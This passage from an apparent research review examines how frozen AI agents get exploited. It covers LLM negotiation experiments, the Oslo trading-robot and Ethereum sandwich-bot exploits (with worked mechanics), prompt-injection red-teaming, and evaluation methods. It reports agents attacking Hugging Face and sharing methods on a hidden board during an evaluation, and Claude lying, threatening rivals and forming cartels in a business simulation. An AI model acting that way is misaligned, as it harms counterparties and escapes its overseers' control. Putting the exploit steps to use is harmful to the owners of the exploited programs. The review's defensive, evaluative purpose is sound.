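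Another model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely completed a purchase. The best models resisted manipulative descriptions, but a business that could try thousands of them against one frozen model might find one that works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate, but it still always took the first proposal in some of the tests.

### Negotiators who know more but gain less

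A buyer has a highest price it will pay, and a seller has a lowest price it will accept. Suppose the owner of one of the coffee stalls wants at least 100 euros for a used grinder, and a buyer would pay up to 150. A sale gives them a gain of 50 euros to divide. At a price of 120 euros, the buyer gets 30 euros, or 60% of the gain. A buyer who knew the owner's limit should be able to push the price down towards 100.

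In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. With every model, the side that knew less got more than half of the gain from trade. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, a less informed buyer got 70% of the gain and a less informed seller got 68%.

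The uninformed side usually opened near the end of the range that suited it best. In about two thirds of negotiations, its first offer was one the other side could not accept. The uninformed side then made concessions but still got the better deal, so its ignorance had the same effect as committing to a tough position. The informed side opened more softly and conceded more, perhaps because it knew a deal was possible.

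GPT-5.2 also rated the messages from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which usually meant misleading the other side without an outright lie. Uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, so they were mildly inclined to believe what they read. A second judge ranked the experiments in nearly the same order for honesty but gave different absolute scores. Credulity did little visible harm in these negotiations, since the credulous side still got the better price.

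In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. Agents given the list understood it. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that buyers with the list attributed to sellers were right.

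Informing sellers did not help them. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, the buyer's average rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's drop could be chance, but the buyer's rise probably isn't. Sellers tended to offer buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, for example, it got almost the same price as when the buyer gave way. Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to write down something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Between informed agents, this made deals no more efficient, and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

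The final price of the car correlated much more strongly with the first price that either side proposed than with how much the two sides cared about price. This suggests that a counterpart could gain from an extreme opening offer, but the researchers did not set the opening prices, so the correlation does not show that those prices caused the final ones.

A tournament between models supports the same conclusion. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models played each other as buyers and sellers in 15,000 negotiations. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller, closed 96% of the possible deals and got 77% of the gain in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of the buyers,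 got only 24% of the gain and closed the fewest deals. With only five models, other differences between them could explain part of these results.

In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. o3 never sold at a loss to another copy of itself. A strong general bargainer can therefore push some weaker agents into deals that lose them money, without training against them.

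### Training a negotiator against a fixed counterpart

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters. It bargained over 802 Amazon products with a fixed seller based on the same model. The buyer's reward was its share of the gain, so buying the grinder for 120 euros would earn 0.6. It got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its limit.

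The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers. For a while, these were so low that the seller often walked away. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little. Later it lowered them again and argued for longer, and about 90% of negotiations ended in a deal. In one example with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56, while the trained buyer opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

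On products it had not seen, the trained buyer scored an average of 0.77 against the seller from training. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, averaged 0.40, and the untrained buyer averaged 0.01. The researchers then told the seller model to plead desperately for a higher price. The trained buyer still scored 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4 and 0.29 for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Sympathy for the pleading seller may have lowered the general models' scores somewhat, but most of the difference already existed with the ordinary seller.

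### Whether the buyer learned one seller's weaknesses or how to bargain

If the buyer had learned only the quirks of its training partner, it should lose its advantage against other sellers. The table shows the two buyers' average scores.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The seller from training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Same model, told to plead | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Same model, told to insult the buyer | 0.50 | 0.13 |
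| Same model, told to refuse nearly all offers | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not met in training | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The test against GPT-5.4 is the most informative because the other sellers all use the model from training. The trained buyer again scored about twice as much as the general model. Its score fell by nearly half, but GPT-5.4's score as a buyer fell by more than half, so the drop mostly reflects a tougher seller. The trained buyer's 0.41 may be too high as an average over all negotiations. The paper gives the same figure for the buyer's share in completed deals, and only 75% of negotiations ended in a deal. Counting failures as zero would give about 0.31 for the trained buyer and 0.17 for GPT-5.4, which leaves the comparison much the same.

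Most of what the buyer learned therefore seems to work on more than one model. It may be skill that would work on anyone, or it may rely on habits that many language models share, such as following the first price. A seller's owner could stop an attack on one model's quirks by switching models, but switching would not stop an attack on a shared habit. A clearer test would train a second buyer against GPT-5.4 and then test both buyers against both sellers. If each buyer did best against the seller it trained with, the difference would show how much of what it learned was specific to that seller.

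Liu and colleagues' software also stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost, which ruled out the most damaging kind of exploitation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had no such safeguard when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to sell to an unmodified copy of itself. With one training method, the average price rose by 47% of the gain to be divided, to above the buyer's limit. The trained seller therefore left the buyer worse off than if the buyer had refused every price above its limit, a very simple fixed policy that guarantees no loss.

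The trained seller's honesty score also fell, by up to 0.72 points, although nobody had rewarded it for deception. Its advantage carried over to more expensive goods. However, the buyer was always the same small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the result is weak evidence of how the seller would do against other buyers.

The researchers also trained buyers against an unmodified seller. These buyers got lower prices mainly through their written messages, since the reduction almost disappeared in a test without messages. A trained seller kept its higher prices without messages but closed deals in only 2.5% of negotiations, compared with 63% when it could write.

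Training against a fixed opponent can also fail. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. The table shows the smaller model's average share of the gain when it was the buyer and the negotiation ended in a deal.

| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini, not used in training |
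|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 11% |
| After imitation | 41% | 36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20% | 12% |

Through imitation, the model learned to negotiate in a way that worked against both opponents, but practice against the fixed opponent undid this. The researchers attribute the loss to the reward, which gave the model nothing extra for walking away from a bad deal, so it learned to close deals on almost any terms. Even against a fixed counterpart, an attacker needs a reward that is higher for good deals than for bad ones.

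### A market where the weaker side did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. The goods were real, whereas the experiments above used imaginary purchases. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had 100 dollars to spend. It posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting its owner.

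Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus versions counted. Agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

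In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for items that sold in more than one version of the market. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences for goods with a median price of $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times. The agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the average difference may come from finding better deals rather than from tougher bargaining.

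The disadvantaged employees did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all the markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. With only 28 people, a modest preference could go undetected, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

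*Project Deal* compares agents of different ability. None of the agents had trained against Haiku or studied how it bargains, so the price gap doesn't measure how exploitable Haiku is. An attacker trained against it might take more. The survey is still relevant to exploitation, because an owner who overlooks an ordinary disadvantage could also overlook a similar-sized disadvantage caused by a targeted attack. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices, so a person with the weaker model probably couldn't have closed the gap with that instruction.

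### Remembering whom to trust

An agent that meets the same counterparts repeatedly could protect itself by remembering how they behaved. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five agents that vote on the terms of a project, such as its budget and location. A proposal needs four votes to pass. One agent wants every negotiation to fail and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. The same agents play 20 games. After each game, every agent updates a score for how much it trusts each of the others, and carries only these scores into the next game.

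In the main setting, the honest agents identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game, they gave it the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of their assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Every game had a set of terms that the four honest agents could have passed without the saboteur, but sometimes one of the four rejected a good proposal to hold out for more, or assumed that the saboteur's opposition had already doomed the proposal.

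The agents did better when the researchers also told them how to use the scores in proposals and votes. In a setting with one tough bargainer among the four honest parties, the share of games that ended in agreement rose as follows:

| Model | No trust scores | Best result with scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 52.5% |

The same instructions brought no significant gain when the scores were random or equal for everyone, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice on how to use them. To test the advice separately, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok agents their own scores, formed without instructions, and added only the advice. In the setting with one tough bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The agents had already identified whom to distrust but had not acted on it, like the car sellers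 who knew what buyers wanted.

Even with this help, Grok agents failed to agree in almost a third of games. The saboteur also had the same aim in every game, which made its record informative. A more patient attacker could first build a misleadingly good record, and an attacker that could return under a new name would escape its record.

In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) gave an agent with frozen weights a fuller memory. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade, and the software then calculates how much each can deliver. The agent keeps notes on past deals and their results, and a profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and willingness to concede. Over 20 episodes, its score for economic health rose from 58.2 to 73.2, compared with 65.2 for a version that did not update its notes between episodes. Each figure is an average of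 only three series of episodes.

An agent that keeps notes on the results of its deals can correct mistakes it would miss if it recorded only its agreements. In the same simulation, a model without this memory reached agreement in 75% of negotiations but scored only 57.1 for economic health, because many of its deals delivered little. Kong and colleagues measured how well the agent learned from trade but did not measure how well it resisted a partner that tried to mislead it.

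Newer models may still have the habits described here. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was slightly more credulous than GPT-5.2 when the other side had more information, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both conceded more than half of the gain to an uninformed opponent. Stronger models released since then may bargain differently. Developers can also train a model to bargain harder, as Liu and colleagues did, but that study trained the buyer against a seller that never changed, and did not then freeze the buyer and train a new seller to exploit it.

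## Cases from deployed trading programs and game-playing agents

Outside a laboratory, attackers have to find a weak program themselves and pay for their own failed attempts, but some have succeeded. In two well-documented cases, traders learned how other people's programs would react and used this to profit at the owners' expense.

### Two day traders and a market maker's robot

Timber Hill, an automated trading company, was a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange. Its program, known in Norway as the robot, offered to buy and sell certain shares all day. It asked a slightly higher price than it offered to pay, and the company aimed to earn the difference. In 2007 and 2008, two day traders who did not know each other, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, each found a weakness in how the robot set its prices. The facts below come mainly from the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment (Norges Høyesterett,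 *HR-2012-00919-A*, 2012).

The robot raised both its buying and selling prices when someone bought shares from it and lowered both when someone sold to it, regardless of the size of the trade. The traders noticed this by watching orders and trades. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper that the system was fairly obvious: "After acting against it a few times ..."

Suppose the robot buys shares at 99 kroner, sells them at 101, and moves both prices by one krone after every trade. A trader buys a large block at the normal price, makes five tiny purchases to push the prices up, and then sells everything back to the robot.

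| Trader's action | Robot then pays | Robot then asks | Trader's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 99 | 101 | 0 |
| Buys 1,000 shares at 101 | 100 | 102 | −101,000 |
| Buys 10 shares each at 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106 | 105 | 107 | −106,200 |
| Sells 1,000 shares at 105 | 104 | 106 | −1,200 |
| Sells the other 50 at 104 | 103 | 105 | 4,000 |

The trader ends with 4,000 kroner and no shares. If the robot had moved its prices by one krone per 1,000 shares, the five small purchases would have raised the prices by only 0.05 kroner, and the trader would have lost about 1,100 kroner.

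The robot's prices changed constantly, but its policy was fixed, as tit-for-tat is. The trade also worked in reverse, starting with a large sale. The traders sometimes lost money. They needed shares that few others were trading, and they had to finish within minutes, before anyone else disturbed the pattern.

Prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances between November 2007 and the end of March 2008, and the other with 30 between January and mid-March. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or about 5,500 kroner per instance. The trading set off automatic alarms at the exchange several times from December 2007. On 14 March 2008, prices in one of the shares swung so much that the exchange paused trading. The court did not mention any repair to the robot when it set out the facts. The charges against the first man cover another two weeks after the pause, so the weakness probably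 lasted at least four months.

### Bots that trade around other people's transactions

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared public record of transactions in digital currencies. New transactions usually wait in a public pool until a validator, a participant picked at random, adds a batch of them, called a block, to the record. Anyone can read the waiting transactions, so some traders run bots that look for a purchase big enough to raise a price. The bots buy just before that purchase and sell just after it, which traders call a sandwich.

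Many exchanges on Ethereum are pools of two currencies that set their prices by a formula. In a common type, the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000 dollars, and a customer is about to spend 1,000 dollars on tokens at any price. A bot first spends 9,000 dollars and receives 900 tokens, which leaves 100 tokens and 10,000 dollars in the pool. The customer's money now buys 9 tokens instead of 500. The bot sells its 900 tokens for 9,991 dollars and keeps 991 of the customer's 1,000 dollars.

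The bot needs the customer's purchase to come next. If someone instead sells 900 tokens to the pool, the seller collects 9,000 dollars, and the bot can then sell its own 900 tokens for only 474 dollars.

Prosecutors in New York accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of arranging this on a large scale in April 2023. According to CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024), the brothers set up 16 validators, chose three traders who ran bots and used bait transactions to learn how the bots traded. The operation itself took about 12 seconds. Flashbots' *Post mortem*, an analysis by the organisation that maintained the software involved, helps to explain how it worked:

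1. The attacker posted trades that would accept any price. Prosecutors counted eight of them. The bots prepared sandwiches around them and sent these to a service that assembles blocks.
2. A validator normally has to commit itself to a block before it can see the contents. An intermediary called a relay keeps the contents hidden until the validator signs a short summary of the block.
3. The attacker's validator signed an invalid summary. The relay checked the signature but not the summary, so it revealed the contents even though the network rejected the block.
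4. The attacker built a new block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same currencies.

Prosecutors put the loss at about 25 million dollars and Flashbots at about 20 million.

The attack combined predictable behaviour with a software flaw. The bots reliably committed large sums to any trade that looked profitable enough, so the attacker could choose what they would try to buy. Predictability alone would probably not have been enough, because the bots had some protection. *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) recounts prosecutors' allegation that the bots had made their purchases conditional on the bait following immediately, but objects that the indictment did not explain why the purchases went ahead without it. The flaw in the relay let the attacker try to separate the purchases from the bait. Without the bait, the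 attacker could still have used the flaw to break up any sandwiches that happened to be in the block, but could not have controlled how much money was in them.

Flashbots released a patch less than 11 hours after the attack. With the patch, relays revealed a block's contents only after successfully publishing it. They also began to refuse requests that came too late in a validator's turn, which blocked a related attack. Miller recounts in *Disclosure* that about three weeks later, the attacker privately reported another weakness, which had never been used.

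These repairs did not change the bots' trading rules, and Flashbots could only urge the owners to reconsider their risks. Bots of this kind had already lost money before the flawed relay software came into use. The defence memorandum cites a news report from March 2021, a year and a half earlier, about a trader who made 250,000 dollars by "poisoning" such trades.

### Where courts drew the line

Both prosecutions ended in acquittal, though neither court declared such trading lawful in general. In Norway, a district court had given the two day traders suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days in 2010, and an appeal court acquitted them a year later. Norway's Supreme Court treated ordinary speculation on short-term price movements as legitimate. But the day traders had made their small purchases to create a movement, which could mislead others in the market about the demand for the shares.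 Expert witnesses testified that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand what was happening. The court thought that understanding it would take training, partly because others could not see that one person was behind all the trades.

All five judges therefore found that the trading fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation. According to the prosecutor Knudsen (2012) in *Robotsaken*, three of them still voted to acquit because, under a general principle of Norwegian law, conduct may fit the wording of an offence without being wrongful enough to punish. They considered the potential for harm, among other factors. The court also found that the men had acted in full transparency, according to the financial news site Finextra. Knudsen concluded that whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party was a robot would depend on the circumstances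 of each case.

In the American case, a jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or signal that matters to the victim's decision, and she ruled that prosecutors had not proved one. She added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral or broke other laws. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets in 2022 and whose fraud charges failed for similar reasons.

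The same conduct could be illegal on a regulated exchange. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation counts some orders as manipulation if they send misleading signals and make genuine orders harder to identify. This test depends on the orders' effect on the market, so they could count as manipulation even if the only victim was a machine. Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator, has quoted the regulation in a decision to fine a trader.

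### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five was a program that learned by self-play to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, in two consecutive games. OpenAI (2019) described this as the first time an AI had beaten the world champions in an esports game. A few days later, from 18 to 21 April, the company let anyone play against the program. It told reporters that it wanted to look for exploits, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*.

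The program won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Packt Hub reports that the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%. Player.One reports that the program won 459 games before its first defeat and that 22 teams beat it at least once. The first to beat it was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, in a 45-minute game.

The bot's defeats were spread unevenly. One team won ten games, almost a quarter of the total, and three others each won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Luck cannot explain ten wins at a 1% chance per game, because a team would need about 1,000 games on average to get them. GamesBeat reports that the most persistent player spent nearly 30 hours on the matches. If games averaged half an hour, nobody could have played more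 than about 60, so the most successful team must have won at least one game in six.

The team may have found a weakness in the program or just played very well. Skill probably explains part of the result, since most of the 115 players who beat the program held the game's highest rank. A match between this team and OG would have helped settle the question. If OG had won easily, a weakness in the program would be the likelier explanation, because the results would have formed a circle like the one among the novice, the cyclic attacker and KataGo.

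The public matches lasted only four days, so other players had little time to copy a winning method the way Go players have copied the cyclic attack.

### Why known cases cannot show how common exploitation is

The two trading cases show that people exploit deployed programs for money, without needing much computation or any access to a program's code. But both cases became known for reasons that would not apply to most exploitation. The day traders chose shares that hardly anyone else traded, so their activity stood out. *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by an official at the Norwegian regulator, reports that three members of the exchange accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading in most of the suspicious cases. The attack on the Ethereum bots appeared in a public record and cost millions of dollars, and someone wrote about it on Twitter within seven hours. An attacker who took small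 sums at irregular intervals from a program that traded popular shares might never attract attention.

Even a victim may not notice the loss. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people with weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals as equally fair. An owner who discovers a loss may repair the program quietly to avoid embarrassment or further attacks, and the attacker has a strong incentive to keep a profitable method secret.

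The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the total, because nobody knows what share of cases exchanges detect. The Norwegian charges covered 72 instances. If exchanges detect 90% of such trading, the total would be about 80, but if they detect 1%, it would be 7,200. Estimating how often programs are exploited would also require knowing how many programs were in use and how many people had tried to exploit them.

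OpenAI Five's matches avoid part of this problem because OpenAI counted every game, including its program's wins. But nobody has established how many of the program's 42 defeats involved a weakness that opponents could have exploited again. The players were also volunteers with no money at stake, so the results don't show how often people would beat a similar program if they could earn a living by doing so.

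The known cases are also a biased sample for judging profits, because prosecutors and journalists rarely hear about someone who studied a trading program for months, lost money and gave up. The typical attempt may therefore earn much less than the known ones, even if successful exploitation is more common than the public record shows.

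## What good performance in ordinary tests tells a safety evaluator

Since the known cases cannot show how often people exploit deployed agents, someone who has to approve an agent usually relies on its test results. If the agent will meet others with different interests, there is an argument that good results are weak evidence of safety:

1. A developer tests an agent and then freezes its policy.
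2. The tests use ordinary conditions and ordinary opponents.
3. After release, an attacker searches for conditions in which the agent fails.
4. Because the policy is fixed, the attacker can bring about the same failure again and again.
5. The agent's losses to this attacker therefore depend on conditions that the tests may never have included, so the test score puts no limit on them.

Suppose the coffee program mishandles one sequence of prices, which comes up by chance on one day in 10,000. The sequence has a 90% chance of never coming up in 1,000 days of testing, but a rival who discovers it can use it every week.

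The argument applies only to ordinary tests. In a small game, an evaluator can instead calculate the agent's exploitability. A good score in ordinary tests is still good evidence that the agent will do well in similar conditions.

### Sampling and searching

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much faster a search finds failures than random testing does. They trained a simulated human-like robot to stay standing and a simulated car to drive without hitting a wall. Each episode began with a random posture or a random track, and there was no opponent.

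A tester needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ random episodes to show that an agent's failure rate is below $\varepsilon$. For 95% confidence, it takes about $3/\varepsilon$ episodes without a failure. A car company that wanted to show fewer than one crash per 100 million miles would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

The search used data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. A neural network learned from this data to predict which starting conditions would cause a failure. The search then drew many random starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The table shows how many episodes each method typically needed to find one failure.

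| Agent | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Standing robot | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car | 1,000 | 5 |

Even 300,000 random episodes, more than the robot's training took, would have about a 1 in 15 chance of revealing no failure. Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the robot, 36 never failed in random tests, so the results could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version over three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

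These failures all came from starting conditions that an ordinary test could have drawn, but an opponent can also create conditions that would almost never arise by chance. Akbir notes on the forum LessWrong that a search for failures then has to cover other agents' behaviour as well as the state of the world, which makes it much harder. The guided method also assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. This may not hold for attacks by opponents, since the cyclic attack on KataGo worked poorly against a very early version.

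### Rerunning the tests after an attack

Suppose a rival has exploited the coffee program for a month, and the owner reruns the release tests to find out why earnings have fallen. The policy and the tests haven't changed, so the score will be the same apart from random variation. The owner might conclude that the program is fine and that something else, such as the weather, reduced earnings.

The evidence of exploitation is in the program's record of use. If earnings have fallen only at stalls that compete with one rival, the owner has reason to look at that rival's prices. When an agent learns during play, however, an attack may change its policy in a way that a repeated test can detect.

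### One weakness in many copies

If a company runs the same program at 500 coffee stalls, a rival who learns to beat one of them can beat them all. Suppose it costs 5,000 euros to find an attack that earns 100 euros per stall. The attack wouldn't be worth finding for one stall, but using it on all 500 would make a profit of 45,000 euros. If every stall had a different policy with a different weakness, none of them would be worth attacking.

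Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of shared weakness in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They count the smallest number of different attacks that would make a chosen share of a group of models fail, and divide it by the number of models. For the 500 identical programs, the result is 1/500, the lowest possible.

In one experiment, 20 varied models that recognise handwritten digits were trained further on answers from a single teacher model. Fewer attacks were then needed to fool 85% of the group, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. The study also found more shared weakness among language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus than among the models they were fine-tuned from. Testing each model separately would not have revealed this shared weakness. The attacks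 altered the models' inputs and used knowledge of their weights, so the experiment does not show how easily an opponent in a game could exploit a whole group.

Language models also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents that ran on the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, so a second copy of an agent is a poor check on the first. For agents on different models, the correlation was 0.40, and ten were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Using several suppliers therefore helps, but less than it would if their agents' errors were independent.

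A competition gives more direct evidence about attacks than ordinary tests do. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, describes one in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They hid instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and websites. They made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Some types of attack worked on several models, and attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator should therefore include attacks developed against the most resistant models available.

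### Attackers need access, resources and a motive

One objection is that the argument assumes a capable attacker. Most agents may never meet one, because an attacker needs somewhere to practise, enough computation and something to gain.

The cost of training an attacker varies widely. Wang and colleagues used 20 GPU-days to train the attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, and 2,223 to train the cyclic attacker. At an assumed price of $50 per GPU-day, that is about $1,000 and $111,000. The larger sum might be a reasonable investment against a program that trades large amounts of money. Some attackers need neither much computation nor access to the program. The Norwegian day traders only watched the robot's prices, and people have copied the cyclic attack by hand.

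The objection holds for an agent that controls little money, has few copies and allows outsiders few attempts. An evaluator can estimate whether an attack would be profitable by multiplying the gain per copy per day by the number of copies and the number of days until a repair, then comparing the result with the cost of the attack. But this estimate depends entirely on how the owner uses the agent, so a high test score does not make an attack less profitable. The estimate also leaves out attackers who want to harm the victim and don't need a profit.

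### Most unusual opponents are harmless

Opponents that moved at random or stood still rarely beat the simulated robots in three of the four games, so a fixed policy does not always fail against unfamiliar behavior. If the agent's opponents do not adapt to it, its failure rate in realistic tests is the right figure to use. One fall in 110,000 episodes may be acceptable for a single robot, but 1,000 copies each running 110 episodes a day would have about one fall a day in total.

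The objection weakens the claim that frozen agents often fail by accident. It does not apply to an attacker, who needs only one harmful way of playing and chooses it deliberately. If such ways of playing are rare, random tests are also less likely to find them.

Some unfamiliar partners cause harm without searching for the agent's weaknesses. For example, the agent that followed an "anti-expert" to the wrong spheres failed badly with a partner that had never trained against it. Tests with unfamiliar partners can reveal such failures.

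### Frozen agents can be audited and do not drift

An auditor can study a frozen agent for months and the findings will stay true, whereas a learning agent may change after the audit. Akbir imagines an agent that its developers check every day. The agent copies a more successful one whose methods do some damage, but each change is small enough to pass the check. The two agents then imitate each other and end up far from what their developers wanted. This is a thought experiment, but people do feed false information to systems that learn. Manheim's examples are fake reviews and traders who place orders they intend to cancel.

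This is a strong reason to freeze an agent, especially if its mistakes could injure someone. But what an attacker learns about a frozen agent also stays true. The audit normally ends when the agent goes on sale, while attackers can keep studying it for as long as people use it. Manheim also argues that older systems become easier to attack as people discover new methods. Freezing therefore favours the defender only if the auditors find the weaknesses first and the owner repairs them.

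Experience cannot corrupt a frozen agent's weights, but a language model's behaviour also depends on what it reads. Anderson gives an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They shared methods on a hidden message board, and one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson adds that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour. An audit of a language-model agent therefore has to cover the notes and messages it will read as well as its weights.

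### What the reports on multi-agent risk show and what they assert

Several reports argue that developers should stop testing agents only one at a time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation". As far as they knew, developers of the leading models ran security tests only on individual systems, an approach the report calls "clearly insufficient".

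The best evidence from Hammond and colleagues concerns groups of agents. In one study they describe, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time when asked to write vulnerable code. When an attacker split the work between a capable, cautious model and a weaker, less cautious one, 43% of attempts succeeded. In an experiment of their own, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite news articles repeatedly. It answered 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly at first, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite.

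These results show that tests of single agents can miss what happens when agents work together or in sequence, but they do not show one agent exploiting another's fixed policy. As evidence of such exploitation, Hammond and colleagues cite the attacks on simulated robots by Gleave and colleagues. Those attacks show that exploitation is possible, but not that it would give agents the "huge advantages" outside the laboratory that the Hammond report says it could.

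Manheim uses simplified models and examples instead of experiments, and argues that such failures are unavoidable because every agent has a simplified picture of the world and of other agents. This seems too strong, because a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move unpredictably and with equal probability can't be exploited, even with no picture of the opponent. In more complicated settings, a simplified picture makes exploitation possible, but researchers still have to test whether an opponent can find the weakness and profit from it.

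Anderson draws on real incidents and finds that developers still do little testing of agents in groups. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, contained only two examples, a set of basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. The incidents are a good reason to test agents in groups, but they are weak evidence about rivals who exploit a frozen agent, because most involved agents that worked together when they should have worked separately. Anderson also predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, but acknowledges that the evidence from the Hugging Face attack is mixed.

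The review also suggests that making agents harder to exploit may lead them to mistreat others. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena. It stopped doing this when Anthropic left out that training. Evaluators who test whether an agent can defend itself should therefore also test how it treats partners who mean no harm.

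### An evaluation with adaptive opponents

A useful evaluation first states how much computation the attacker gets, how many practice games it may play and what it can see of the agent. Without these details, nobody can interpret a failed attack. Tseng and colleagues judge a Go program partly by how much computation it takes to train an attacker that beats it. They also ask whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, and whether it can overcome its weaknesses when given more time per move.

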